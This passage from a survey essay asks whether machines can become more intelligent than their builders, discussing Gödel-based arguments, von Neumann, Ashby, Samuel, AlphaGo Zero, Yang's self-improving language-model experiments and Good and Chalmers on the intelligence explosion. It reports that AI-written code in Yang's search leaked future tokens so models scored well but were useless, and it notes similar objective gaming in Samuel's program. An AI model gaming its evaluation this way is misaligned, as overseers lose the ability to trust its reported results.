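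Alexander cites Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures" as anticipating his own view that designers know their products. The philosopher Koellner quotes the remark in its context, a discussion of whether people invented mathematics. Gödel reasoned that if they had, they would know everything about it, so a question that nobody could ever settle would show that mathematics is more than a human creation. He exempted machines because people build them from given material.

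Truthfulness is the harder condition to meet. Alexander argues that anyone designing a highly intelligent machine would design it not to believe false mathematics. But designers can aim for a truthful machine without knowing whether they have succeeded. The builders of a language model have all of its code, including every number set during training, and they know that it sometimes states falsehoods. Such a model has no level on Alexander's scale, and neither does a mathematician who believes even one false theorem.

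A machine may also learn things after its designer has finished building it. Alexander replies that at any given moment it has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the designer what they were before comparing the two. The theorem then holds, but it compares the machine with a designer who has been given everything the machine found out. It does not show that a designer without that information would stay ahead.

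The scale measures only part of what people mean by intelligence. Alexander later accepted, in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it. A machine could rank below its designer and still be faster and better at solving practical problems. Alexander suggests that later generations might look more capable even as their knowledge declined. The scale also takes no account of time, since it counts everything an agent would list if it could go on forever.

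The theorem also doesn't show how soon a line of machines must end. A descent from a high enough ordinal can take a billion steps or any other finite number. Alexander compares such a descent to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but always dies in the end.

Alexander pointed out the largest exception himself. Two designers could each write half of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other. If they trusted each other, both could trust the machine, but neither could write the program P, because doing so requires the whole code. The machine might then outrank them both. He later narrowed this exception. If one parent had made both designers, and could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint machine, the machine would still rank below that parent. He named the pattern after the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that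 no line of organisms can continue for ever with only one parent in each generation. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit, because a designer that picks one of several machines, knowing that whichever it picks will be truthful, outranks all of them.

The exception for collaborators probably covers most large machines. It applies whenever nobody knows the whole machine, even if the engineers keep no secrets. So the theorem, though correct, does not rule out a company's staff building something more intelligent than any of them.

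### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's sentence

A better-known argument compares machines with people in general, not just their builders. It starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Raatikainen explains in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that, by this theorem, every consistent formal system containing elementary arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

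In effect, Gödel's sentence reads "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system could then derive a contradiction. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true because this is what it states.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to machines in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961). He held that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic will have a sentence that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. He concluded that "minds are essentially different from machines". The mathematician Emil Post had made a similar point in 1941, writing that once somebody has made the machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove" (quoted in Copeland, *The Mathematical Objection*). The physicist Roger Penrose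 later developed Lucas's argument.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give a version that uses a short program instead of a sentence. Suppose that a checker, A, examines programs and reports whether they are certain to stop. It may also answer "don't know", and it always gives some answer. Now take a program G that does the following:

- ask A whether G is certain to stop;
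- if A answers yes, run for ever;
- if A answers anything else, stop at once.

If A answered yes, G would run for ever and A would be wrong. If A never makes a mistake, it therefore cannot answer yes, and so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can work out from this that G stops, even though A cannot give that answer. Retraining A to handle G would not help for long, because someone could write the same kind of program for the retrained checker.

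Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system cannot be free of mistakes, be trusted to be so, and also solve every problem that people can provably solve. They do not conclude that machines can never match people. The proof depends on the trust, because without it people know only that G stops if A never makes a mistake.

Lucas's argument needs the same kind of trust. People can prove only that Gödel's sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, people must know that the system is consistent. They may be able to see this for some simple systems, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, describes the argument as relying on such insight. But Lucas needs people to see it for a machine that matches all of human mathematical reasoning, which would require knowing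 that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

People don't know that their own reasoning is consistent. Even a logician as careful as Gottlob Frege built a system of axioms for arithmetic that contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell found in 1902. People usually notice and correct such mistakes, but a machine could do the same. Turing wrote in a 1948 report, quoted by Copeland, that the objection applies only if "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result".

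The argument also applies to people. Suppose program G queries a particular mathematician, instead of A, about whether G will stop. If she never makes mistakes, she cannot answer yes, though her colleagues can see that G will stop. Nobody would conclude from this that her colleagues are more intelligent than she is.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his own theorem. In *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, a lecture he gave at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or there are mathematical problems that are absolutely undecidable, in Kossak's summary. Gödel could not see how to prove either one, whereas Lucas and Penrose claimed to have established the first.

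A more recent reply concerns Gödel's second theorem, which shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove a certain formula expressing its own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that this formula is a stronger condition than consistency requires. It claims that the standard axioms for whole numbers can verify their own consistency in another sense, through a procedure that deals with the system's actual derivations. If so, machines are less limited than Lucas supposed, but the objection about human consistency applies whether or not the paper is right.

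Even if Lucas were right, a machine could still surpass people at almost everything else. Fox accepts only two limits on all machines, however intelligent: they cannot break the laws of physics, and they cannot compute any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. Fox argues that known physics offers no way around the second limit. That limit also applies to people with pen and paper, so it gives them no advantage over machines.

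### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann took up the builder's problem in a 1948 lecture on automata, by which he meant both machines and living things. *The general and logical theory of automata* sets out an argument for a limit. An automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as equipment to read the description and carry it out. It therefore seems that the builder must be more complicated than its product, and that complexity must fall with each generation.

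He then pointed out that this contradicts "the most obvious things that go on in nature". Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms from simpler ones. To find out what was wrong with the argument, he designed an automaton on paper. It floats in a reservoir with a large supply of spare parts, of about a dozen kinds, and has three components:

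- a constructor, which builds any automaton whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which has the constructor build the new automaton and the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new automaton and releases it.

If this automaton is given a description of its own three components, it will build another automaton like itself, complete with a copy of the description. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because von Neumann's design uses it twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without having to interpret it.

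The constructor can also build things larger and more complicated than itself if someone gives it a long enough description, just as a cook can follow a recipe she could never have invented. If the description covers the automaton plus some additional device, the automaton will reproduce itself and make the device as well. A random change to the part describing the device alters what later generations make but leaves them able to reproduce, while most other changes would stop reproduction.

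Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain minimum level of complexity probably produce only automata simpler than themselves. Above that level, they can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems.

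His design disproves the claim that builders must always be more complicated than what they build. It does not show where the threshold is, and he admitted that nobody had a rigorous definition of "complication". Complication is also not the same as intelligence, since a very complicated machine can be useless. The design does not show where a better description would come from if no person supplied it.

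### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

A machine that improved itself would have to write a description of a better version of itself. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) examined whether any machine could keep doing this without limit. He traced the question to von Neumann, who had hoped machines could get past what he called the "complexity barrier". Many AI researchers thought machines could not, and called the belief in unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

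Their main evidence was half a century of failure. Programs could learn from experience only within an area that somebody had defined in advance, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical ideas, and its successor Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Both seemed to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Hall accepted that many programs could improve only up to a limit, but asked whether this was true of every possible program. The evidence has also changed since he described automatic programming as one of the least developed branches of AI, because machines now routinely write code.

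Critics also argued that chimpanzees can learn but will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that people, who learn far more, still do not become cleverer at an ever-increasing rate. Their other argument was that every learner has to favour some explanations over others. A stronger preference makes it learn faster but narrows the range of things it can learn.

Hall countered that evolution also searches for improvements, and that if every such search soon stopped finding them, life should have got no further than single cells. He also cited Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which provably finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations.

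Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old and may become too set in his ways to accept a new idea. The community replaces its members and, from time to time, its basic assumptions. Because its members favour different explanations, it can find one that works when any one member might have failed to. Hall concluded that unlimited learning is possible, and that a machine with human-level intelligence would be enough to achieve it, because people could build a community of such machines.

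Hall's argument is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that such improvement will happen. It extrapolates from the fact that science has not reached a ceiling so far, and Hall himself criticised a similar extrapolation from experience. It also starts with a machine that already matches people.

Hall thought that if people can learn without limit, they could in theory understand anything a machine discovers, given enough time. Machines would then be faster and have more capacity, but would not differ from people in kind. However, a large enough difference in speed can look like a difference in kind, as with the chess program.

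### Testing the arguments on size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, presents seven joke proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Each adapts a familiar argument about intelligence by replacing intelligence with size. In one, nobody will ever build anything larger than an adult because biologists cannot fully explain how a single cell grows into one. In another, "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts exceed people "in narrow dimensions", much as sceptics concede that calculators are good at arithmetic.

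People have built ships and cranes larger than themselves, so any argument against machines more intelligent than their builders must contain a mistake if it would equally rule out machines larger than their builders. The argument that von Neumann set out to refute has this problem. Applied to size, it would mean that builders must be bigger than their products because they contain a full description of them, but the plans for a ship are much smaller than the ship. The bootstrap argument also fails, at least when it rests only on past attempts, because every attempt to build a machine larger than a person had failed before the first success.

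Garfinkel and colleagues also parody Hall's more optimistic argument. They "prove" that no machine could be larger than humans, since humans can be any size by standing on chairs or climbing on each other's shoulders. This is a little unfair to Hall, because working through a program by hand does produce its results, while standing on a chair doesn't make anyone taller. But it is a reasonable warning against treating what people could do with unlimited help or time as something they can already do.

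Alexander's theorem does not carry over directly to physical size, because knowing a ship's dimensions does not make a shipwright any bigger. However, Alexander told readers who disliked calling his scale "intelligence" that they could rename it without affecting the mathematics. If they called it "largeness", the theorem would prove that no agent can design a larger agent whose code and truthfulness it knows. This would be true, but it would not limit the physical size of what people can build. It would be a mistake to take "largeness" in its everyday sense, and the same caution applies to "intelligence".

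The seventh joke proof combines Gödel's theorem with quantum mechanics. It consists of some integrals, a remark that the remaining details are too technical for a general reader, and the conclusion that "supersized machines cannot be made". This is unfair as a parody of Lucas, because readers can check each step of his argument and find the doubtful one, the assumption that people can know they are consistent. Nothing about size corresponds to that assumption. The joke about height, weight and volume better matches how people use his conclusion. A mile-long steel cable is thinner than a person, but that does not make the person larger overall. Similarly, a machine that cannot prove one peculiar sentence might be more intelligent than the people who can.

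The comparison with size is also incomplete, because a builder uses his own intelligence to make an intelligent machine, while a shipwright does not use his own height to make a long ship. A sceptic can therefore accept that small people build large machines and still ask what would make a machine more intelligent than its builder.

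## How selection and learning take a machine past its builder

W. Ross Ashby offered an answer in 1952, in a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He asked whether a machine could win with a deeper strategy than its designer had, without relying on brute calculation. A machine using brute calculation can beat its designer by checking so many lines of play that it never overlooks a capture, while still judging positions by the criteria the designer wrote. Shannon had already thought such a win likely.

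Nobody can follow every line of play to the end of a chess game, so players have to judge unfinished positions by criteria such as the safety of the king. Ashby proposed letting the machine improve these criteria. A random source makes small changes to them, the machine plays games with each version, and it keeps the changes associated with winning. For example, if the designer values bishops and knights equally, a random change might make bishops worth slightly more. If that version wins more games, the machine keeps it, and now has a criterion that the designer never thought of and might dispute.

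Conant (1981), in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, reprinted the paper in a chapter called *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, whose introduction extends the question from chess to design in general. Ashby argued that a machine that learns from experience can show more design than its builder put into it, because its environment keeps sending it information. This contradicts an assumption behind one traditional argument for God's existence, that nothing can show more design than its designer gave it. On Ashby's account, the machine's true designer is both its builder and its environment, which for the chess player includes every opponent who exploits a bad move. By the time the collection appeared, a program had beaten the world backgammon champion.

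### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the idea to any problem. He wrote that the Romans would have gained little by breeding stronger slaves. Physical power grew only when people used sources other than their own muscles, and a workman of the 1950s might control a thousand horsepower while supplying about a tenth of one horsepower himself. Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify thought in the same way. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared it to the engine of a bulldozer.

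Ashby asked where the answers to people's problems come from, rather than what intelligence really is. He observed that any random sequence contains every answer if it is long enough. A doodling child, for example, might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is true for every x. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so a series of 73 left-or-right turns can encode it. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that code more than a hundred thousand times a second.

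Neither the air nor the child is a mathematician, because both produce the false "= 2" as readily as the true version. After some training the child stops writing the false versions, and so becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby thought geniuses stand out for their skill in discarding most new ideas, and that people wrongly admire them for generating ideas, which is easy.

This led him to the familiar objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared it to a rule medieval engineers might have stated, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. But a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace, because his muscles only have to move the coal, which supplies the power. Similarly, a designer can use a little selection to set up something that does much more selecting.

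Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green has made a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. The example shows how the amount of selection can grow, but finding a number in a directory takes little intelligence, and the man could have done it himself.

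Ashby's other example, which is closer to the real problem, is a government that might want an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. These conditions are easy to state, but finding an economy that meets them may be beyond anyone, so Ashby wanted to give that task to the machine.

Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the homeostat. Its four boxes of components, each with a needle, acted on one another through feedback. The device tried new settings, from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and came to rest only when all four needles were stable at the centre. If a bystander rearranged the connections, it would search again. Ashby had specified the condition for rest, but he had not foreseen which combinations would satisfy it.

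### Twenty yes-or-no choices

How useful such a machine is depends on how long it must search. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible designs works. If the machine can only test complete designs, finding the one that works by random trial will take about a million attempts on average.

The search is much shorter if the machine can test each choice separately. A random guess at a yes-or-no choice is right half the time, so each choice takes two guesses on average, and all 20 take about 40. At one trial a minute, testing whole designs would take about two years, while testing single choices would take about 40 minutes. If the machine also records its failures, it needs at most 20 tests, because when "yes" fails, the answer must be "no". Ashby's lower bound for such a search is also 20, the number of binary digits needed to write the answer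 down. The builder has to supply only the test and, like the teacher of Turing's child machine, doesn't need to know the answer.

In most real designs, some choices depend on others. The best material for a wing may depend on the wing's shape, so testing materials alone won't identify the best one. The table gives the average number of random trials needed when the 20 choices fall into groups and the machine can test each group separately, but not the individual choices within a group.

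| Choices in each group | Groups | Possibilities per group | Average random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Ashby's example had a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each. At one trial a second, searching through whole designs would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long, while searching through the components separately would take a little over a day.

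Ashby expected real problems to be closer to the easy end, for several reasons. Many systems consist of parts that affect each other only some of the time. In many others a small change has a small effect, so a searcher can try a few values and move towards the better ones, as aircraft designers do. Past experience also rules out whole regions. A searcher can often search a model instead of the world. Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. Ashby considered chess unrepresentative because moving a rook one square can transform a position. He had less evidence about economies, and claimed only that the possibility was still open.

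### When the test is poor or missing

A combination lock with 20 switches stays shut whether 19 of them are right or none, so a failed attempt doesn't help in choosing the next one. A machine's only advantage over a person here is speed, and adding switches soon cancels it. With 60 switches, trying every combination at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

Occasional test errors also cause trouble. If the machine tests each of the 20 choices once, and each test has a 90% chance of giving the right result, it gets the whole design right only 12% of the time. If the errors are random, running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 57%.

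Selection can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A government could meet Ashby's targets for employment and for family income above £500 a year by conscripting everyone who is out of work and paying each family £501. The builder no longer has to know the solution, but he still has to know what would count as one, and for an economy that may be nearly as hard.

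### Samuel's draughts program

A game of draughts gives a single result after about 34 moves by each side, and that result does not show which moves were good. Samuel therefore needed a way to judge play before the game ended, and he got one from the program's ability to look ahead.

Before each move, the program looked ahead at least three moves, and as many as 20 when there were captures to work through. It scored the positions it reached and assumed that its opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. The score combined the advantage in pieces with 16 other terms, which the program chose from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

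A score based on looking ahead is normally more reliable than one based on the present position alone. The program therefore compared the score it had given the position at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead. Suppose it had scored the earlier position at +4, with +6 for mobility and −2 for control of the centre, and looking ahead now gave +9. The earlier score was too low, so mobility probably deserved more weight and control of the centre less. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these corrections and used it to set the weights. A term that repeatedly ranked last went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another term replaced it.

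The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, a crude way to try to get it out of a dead end. Unlike in Ashby's scheme, most of the variation was not random, because the program compared scores to work out which way to change each weight.

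Samuel described a first series of 28 games. Alpha played extremely badly in the first seven and won three. It won six of the next seven, and by the third set of seven some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". By the end people considered it a better-than-average player, although it lost five of its last seven games against Beta, which by then had Alpha's improvements.

Learning was erratic, partly because an opponent's bad play misled the program about which terms mattered. After Samuel changed the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. He also began requiring a majority of wins before Beta copied Alpha, so that one lucky game would not count as progress.

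In his paper, Samuel drew the general conclusion that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its author. The tests he described in detail were games between Alpha and Beta, comparisons with the moves of masters, and the opinions of people who had played against the program. These tests make his claim believable, since he did not present himself as a strong player, but a scored match between him and the program would have been more direct evidence.

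The program worked out weights Samuel did not know, but it could use only the terms on his list. He had found some of these more or less by accident, such as a measure of how the pieces were spread about one diagonal of the board. Expert players seemed to use some concepts he could not define and so could not include. After 28 games the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

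Samuel also saw that what the program learned depended heavily on the test. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have learned to lose its pieces and kept improving at it. He mentioned a subtler failure in a note. The program adjusted its scoring to make its immediate scores match those it got by looking ahead, and it could have made them match perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. He prevented this by making the piece advantage a fixed part of the score.

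Later work confirmed that the method worked but had limits. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay masters. He had replaced the simple sum of terms with tables that accounted for how terms combined, and he trained the program on published games. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue, he admitted that his hopes for the tables had not been realized. Even players well below master level had found the program's weaknesses and steered it into positions that it played very badly. He now called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. He thought people learn faster because experts tell them how they think, and he wanted to give the program the same help.

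### AlphaGo Zero

The strongest later demonstration of Samuel's approach was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without expert help, by playing only against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published the results in October 2017. Go has far more possible positions than draughts, and programmers had never managed to write down good criteria for judging them.

AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go and a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, whose adjustable numbers DeepMind had set at random. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training moved that first guess closer to the result of the search and the estimate closer to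 the actual outcome of the game, so the next search started from a better guess. Samuel's program had also looked ahead to correct its immediate judgement in much the same way, but he had to supply the terms it used to judge a position, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network formed its own.

DeepMind also used a version of Alpha and Beta. From time to time, a new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

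After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against the strongest previous version, which had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. One of AlphaGo Zero's builders, Fan Hui, was a professional player and former European champion who had lost 5–0 to an early AlphaGo in 2015. By 2017 nobody, on the team or elsewhere, could have shown the program how to play at its level.

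Ashby would have asked how much of this was calculation. DeepMind tested the network without search, playing only its first guess. Its rating was 3,055, not far below the 3,144 of the version that had beaten Fan Hui with search. The network therefore played at about professional level without looking ahead, which is good evidence that it had learned to judge positions and was not merely calculating faster. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate games between human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it after a day of training.

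Go suits this method unusually well because the rules are exact, practice games are easy to run, and the final score determines who won. Mathematics has a comparable advantage where a computer can check a proof, and machines have done very well there too. In most other work, the builder has to create the test as well as the machine.

### Three experiments with language models

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) applied selection and learning to language models. Yang asked whether an AI system can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it, and divided the question into three parts: what a model knows, what data it learns from, and what procedure trains it.

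The experiment on knowledge used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training a model directly on so little text works badly because each fact appears in only one or two forms. Yang had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, list the people, things and ideas in each text and then write about how they were related, which produced 455 million tokens of new text. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 39.49% of multiple-choice questions about the original texts before training on the new text and 56.22% afterwards, without access to the originals during the test. Training on the originals alone lowered its score.

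Because GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, the improvement might have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. Yang repeated the experiment with a model about as capable as the one being trained. The scores were lower but still rose steadily as the amount of new text grew, and they ended above what GPT-4 scored without access to the texts. GPT-4's greater knowledge therefore cannot explain the whole gain. But the facts all came from human writers, so the model learned more of what they had written and nothing new to them.

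Yang's experiment on data used no stronger teachers. The method finds pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, trains a model to write one of each pair from the other, and then uses that model to generate new documents from the whole collection. A fresh model trains on the originals and the new documents together. Yang compared it with a model trained only on the originals, repeated many times, and with one trained on 20 times as much original text. The generated documents gave 43% of the benefit of the extra text for a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers, and 58% for one with 6 billion. The models improved without any new information from outside, much as a student can get more from a textbook by writing notes on how its chapters connect, but fresh human text was still considerably better.

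The third experiment is closest to Ashby's amplifier. A language model proposed ideas for training another model, wrote the code and ran it on a cluster of computers. The score of each idea went back to the model, which then combined successful ideas or looked for quite different ones. Yang gave it two tasks, with these results:

| Task | Starting point | Best result of the search | Best human result |
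|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small model on mathematics problems, after a fixed training time | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the mathematics task, the human competitors were students on a Stanford course who had worked on the same problem as an assignment. The search tried about 500 ideas, and the highest scorer beat the best student by 0.6 percentage points. That lead is too narrow to show that the search was better than the student, but it was clearly competitive. On the speed task, the search's solution nearly halved the original time but still took more than nine times as long as the best human solution.

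With GPT-5 on the speed task, a search that used feedback from earlier results did better than generating the same number of ideas independently. But of the three 2025 models Yang used, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving as the search went on, while the other two soon levelled off. Yang also tried training a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for their scores. The average idea improved, but the best idea, which matters more for discovery, did not.

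Yang also met the problem of the poor test. In the speed task, a model has to predict each token from the ones before it. Several times during early development, the AI-written code changed the network so that information about later tokens leaked into the prediction. The resulting models scored very well but were useless. Yang then locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time in the final test. Yang did not test whether the winning ideas would also work on larger models or other data, so some may suit only these two tasks.

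### Surpassing or only trying more often

In the last chapter, Yang argues that all three results came from quantity making up for lower quality. Machines write worse text than people but can produce any amount of it, and they are weaker researchers but do not get tired. Yang therefore asks whether a created system can "genuinely surpass its creator, not merely out-grind them".

Yang's reason for hope comes from physics. In 1915 Albert Einstein published his equations for gravity. When he applied them to the whole universe two years later, he found that they did not allow a universe containing matter to stay the same size. Astronomers believed that the universe did stay the same size, so he added a term to make this possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that more distant galaxies are moving away faster, as they would in the expanding universe that the original equations allowed. Yang concludes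 that the equations "knew more than Einstein did", and presents this as a suggestive analogy, not a proof.

The analogy supports Turing's point that knowing a fact does not mean knowing all its consequences. It is weaker as an example of a creation more intelligent than its creator, because a person had to work out the equations' consequences, as the Russian physicist Alexander Friedmann did in 1922.

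Ashby's view of genius also makes Yang's contrast less sharp. If intelligence consists in selecting well among possibilities, then trying a great many and keeping the right ones counts as intelligence. Human researchers work this way too. The 2.1-minute record, for example, comes from a public contest in which people build on each other's entries. A better test is what the machine can do after the search ends. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, but afterwards its network could choose strong moves immediately, so in Go it had surpassed its builders. Yang's search had not surpassed its builders on the speed task, where its best recipe was still far slower than one people had already found.

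## Machines as builders of better machines

Yang's third experiment gave a language model a small part of an AI researcher's job. I. J. Good had asked what would happen if a machine could do the whole job better than anyone. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
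2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". At the time, he thought machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

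Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still never design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can design a machine better than any that people can design, so it can design one better than itself.

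Good argued that a machine that surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. But teams design machines, so such a machine might still be a worse designer than the team that built it. One answer is to run many copies of it, though identical copies would share the same blind spots.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

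1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. He thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to build successors, or would prevent others from doing so.

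The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels. The published version defines them, but only by comparison with people, and it leaves open how to compare the intelligence of two very different systems.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The main objection, made by Lucas and Penrose, is that the brain does something no computer can. Chalmers replied that even Penrose regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so people might build another such mechanism whether or not it counts as a computer.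 Others object that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

Chalmers's second premise depends on people building AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Similarly, a perfect simulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Builders can usually improve a learning program, for example by refining its learning procedure or training it for longer.

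Chalmers thought it unlikely that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, or that people's ability to build intelligence stops at their own level, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. A more practical worry is that not all machine learning is extendible, since a program that learns only to imitate experts is not trained to surpass them. Judging by DeepMind's Go networks, learning extends furthest when the test of success does not depend on human skill.

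### Diminishing returns and the ability to design

Chalmers's third premise rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thought this was the most promising place to attack his argument. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its builders and AI++ requires a hundredfold gain, whether later machines reach AI++ depends on the size of the gain in each later generation.

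| Gain in successive generations | Total after 10 generations | Generations needed for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 2.6 times | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | 1.3 times | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 1.2 times | Never; it levels off at 1.21 times |

In the middle row, each gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation. Improvement never stops, but at one generation a second, the hundredfold gain would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Improvement without limit is therefore not enough unless the gains also stay large.

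Chalmers replied that the gains might even grow. He suggested that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. But a single example is weak evidence for a general rule, and Turing also had an excellent education and the work of other mathematicians to build on.

Chalmers's other reply was that speed could make up for small gains in intelligence. If processors double in speed after every two years of a designer's work, and the designers are machines running on the newest processors, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds four years, so the speed would pass any given figure within that time. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubted that human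 thought is anywhere near the physical limit. The calculation also holds only if every part of the cycle speeds up, including the construction of chip factories.

The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a machine's score rises by 10% each generation, its score on a logarithmic version of the same scale rises by a fixed number of points, which is a shrinking percentage. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit people's ordinary sense of how intelligent something is.

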